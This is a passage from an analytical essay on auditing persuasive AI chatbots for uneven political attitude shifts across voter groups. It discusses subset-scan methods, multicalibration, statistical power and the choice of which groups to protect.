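$$z_i = \begin{cases} +2d_i & \text{if the user talked with the trained model} \\ -2d_i & \text{if the user talked with the control version} \end{cases}$$

If young Democrats rise by 7 points on average with the trained model and by 1 with the control version, their scores average +14 in the trained-model half and −2 in the control half. The average across both halves is 6, which is the group effect. The same calculation works for any group, so the auditor can search for unusual average scores as it did for unusual acceptance rates.

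The learner is much harder to adapt. A classifier can sort the same records thousands of times, but each new version of a chatbot changes people's attitudes differently, so each round would require new conversations. With 4,000 users per round, 1,300 rounds would take 5.2 million conversations. A developer would probably use a reward model to predict the attitude changes in most rounds and test the chatbot on real users only occasionally.

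Those predictions would have to be accurate for every group. Multicalibration, a standard that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed independently of the work on fairness gerrymandering, requires something close to this. A predictor is calibrated if its predictions are right on average, so that users with a predicted shift of 5 points have an average shift of about 5. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a large class of overlapping groups. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) notes that the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

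Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, applied a weaker version of this standard to treatment effects. They trained a predictor on a large observational dataset, then used a small randomized trial to find groups for which its average prediction was wrong and correct those predictions. They wanted the predictions to stay accurate in new populations, but a developer could use the same approach to correct a reward model with a small experiment.

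Accurate predictions don't make the shifts equal, so the developer would still need to limit them. For example, a multicalibrated reward model could correctly predict that young Democrats will move up 6 points and older Democrats down 6.

### Existing searches for unusual effects

The closest published method to this kind of audit is Treatment Effect Subset Scan, from McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. It searches a randomized experiment for the group that the treatment affected most:

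1. It compares the outcome of each treated person with those of control participants who have exactly the same traits, and calculates how unusual the outcome is.
2. It searches for the group with the most surprising number of unusual outcomes. It adjusts one trait at a time until the result stops improving, then starts again from a new random group.
3. To rule out luck, researchers can shuffle the record of who got the treatment, repeat the search many times and see how often it finds an equally striking group.

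The search is fast because it checks only a small fraction of the possible groups. With US states, for example, the method ranks the states by their share of unusual outcomes and checks only the top one, the top two and so on. This leaves 50 sets to check for each definition of "unusual", out of about 10¹⁵ possible sets.

McFowland and colleagues applied the method to a Tennessee experiment on class sizes. It identified a group of pupils who may have responded to having a teacher's aide, though people had generally considered aides ineffective. The researchers also cite a reanalysis of the Perry preschool experiment that concluded only girls had benefited.

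The method tests whether the treatment affected anyone, but a political auditor needs to know whether it affected some people differently. A persuasive AI moves most people, so the search might return a very large group. The developer could subtract the average shift from the treated users' ratings before searching, but this would be another adaptation of the method.

*Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (2023) reported that little research had connected algorithmic fairness with differences in treatment effects. Nobody appears to have published a test for fairness gerrymandering in the attitude shifts that an AI causes.

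### How many groups a developer can test

With ten traits, the problem is the number of users, not computing time. The table shows the smallest shift that the developer would detect 80% of the time. It assumes 100,000 users, half of them in the control group, and ratings with a standard deviation of 15 points. It also assumes that the traits are unrelated and that each divides users in half.

| Traits that define the group | Number of such groups | Users in each | One planned test | Search of all 59,049 groups |
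|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 960 | 12,500 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 3,125 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 15,360 | 781 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 | 8.5 | 17.5 |

The last column uses the usual 5% threshold for significance divided by the number of groups, which limits false positives. This roughly doubles the smallest detectable shift, a modest increase given the tens of thousands of extra comparisons. The small size of the groups raises it more. More than half of the 59,049 groups have fewer than 800 users, so a search couldn't reliably detect a shift of less than about 6 points in any of them. Real traits rarely divide people evenly, which would make many groups smaller still.

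Larger groups are easier to test, and the examples at the start of this section involve only two traits each. A search limited to groups defined by three or fewer traits would find both examples if the developer recorded age and district. The main risk is that the developer didn't record the relevant trait.

### Which groups deserve protection

The choice of traits can have odd results. Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's hate speech rules, which a 2017 ProPublica investigation described. The rules protected any group defined by a combination of protected traits, such as black women, but not black children, because age wasn't a protected trait. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who build machine-learning systems often struggle to specify groups by hand, and gives this as one reason companies have made little use of multicalibration. Its algorithm doesn't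 need a list of groups. But limits on political influence require a judgment about which groups matter, and an algorithm can't make that judgment by finding groups with large errors.

If a developer caps only the shifts of Democrats and Republicans, shifts among independents remain uncapped. In the earlier example of a cap, the penalty reduced the value of a one-point shift in camp A to 0.29. A one-point shift among independents would still be worth 1, so training would direct more effort at them. A single cap for all independents would help, but many of them consistently lean toward one party. If those who lean left and those who lean right move in opposite directions, their average shift can stay at zero. A separate cap for each group of leaners would be safer.

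A party's average attitude can stay the same while its moderates move toward the other party and its strongest supporters become more extreme. The first shift may change votes, and the second may affect who donates, volunteers or runs for office. To sort people into these groups, the developer has to record how strongly they support their party before the conversation, because the conversation can change it.

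**Race, religion and region.** Some groups deserve protection because others have tried to keep them from voting, even if they are too small to change a party's average much. If a religious minority makes up 2% of a party's supporters and an AI lowers their stated likelihood of voting by 10 points, the party's average falls by only 0.2 points. Region matters partly because many countries elect their legislatures by district. A developer who wants to protect these groups has to ask users for sensitive information, or have an independent auditor collect it without sharing it with the developer.

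There is a strong case for protecting pivotal voters, those who could decide an election, but nobody knows exactly who they are in advance, and they change from one election to the next. The developer could give more weight to voters in close districts instead of defining a group. In the example above, if each of those voters counts four times as much as other voters, the party's average shift rises from zero to about 1.9 points toward the other party. This requires only one extra test, but someone still has to choose the weights.

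**Supporters of small parties.** In a country with many parties, voters can move between two left-wing parties without changing the average on a left–right scale. Small shifts can also have large effects. If parties need 5% of the vote to enter parliament, a party with 5.2% that loses a twentieth of its voters falls to 4.94% and may lose all its seats. If violations are weighted by size, this one would barely count. Lin and colleagues compared two leading candidates in each country, which is reasonable for measuring persuasion but can't show how supporters of smaller parties moved among the alternatives.

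People who trust AI moved further than others in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment. If a model learns to get most of its reward from people who are easy to persuade, they have a reasonable complaint, even if they come equally from every party and aren't a political group in the usual sense.

### Whether enough limits rule out all influence

A critic could object that this list has no natural end. Any persuasive conversation moves some people more than others, and someone can always describe the people it moved most as a group. If every such group counts, no model that influences anyone could pass.

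Kearns and colleagues accept a version of this objection. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified, so they don't try to protect every conceivable group. Instead, the developer chooses a class of groups, defined by traits, before seeing the results. The class must be simple enough that the developer can tell real violations from noise, given sufficient data. It includes "the people who moved most" only if some combination of the chosen traits describes them.

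Adding more groups also doesn't automatically reduce a model's influence. If the limit applies to differences between groups, a model that moves everyone by 3 points passes however many groups there are. If the limit caps each group's shift at 4 points, a model can still move everyone by up to 4. In the crime experiment, the classifier kept about half of its advantage over guessing even after the auditor could find no violations. This is only an analogy, since a classifier's accuracy isn't the same as a chatbot's influence, but it is some evidence that a system can remain useful under a large class of limits.

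The objection is stronger when the developer has to prove compliance. In a group of 98 users, a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate, even without a correction for multiple tests. A developer who had to show that every combination of ten traits had moved less than 4 points would usually fail, even if the model had no effect on anyone. The limits could then block all influence just because the groups are small.

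Restricting the class to politically consequential groups largely solves this problem. If the developer uses four yes-or-no traits instead of ten, there are 80 groups besides the group of everyone, and the smallest each have 6,250 of the 100,000 users. A search could reliably detect a shift of about 1.6 points even in those groups. Kearns and colleagues also see value in a simple class because people can understand what each group represents.

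A short list of traits still leaves room for gerrymandering, because opposite shifts in groups that differ on an unlisted trait can cancel out. Parties would also have reason to fight over the list. A party whose supporters are mostly rural might want a limit for rural voters, while its opponents might prefer one for renters or students. The developer could reduce both problems by having an outside body choose the list before training, and by checking a wider set of traits after each release. If the check finds a large shift in a new group and a second experiment confirms it, the body could add that group to the list. The new limit would come too late for people the model had already moved, but it would apply to the next version.
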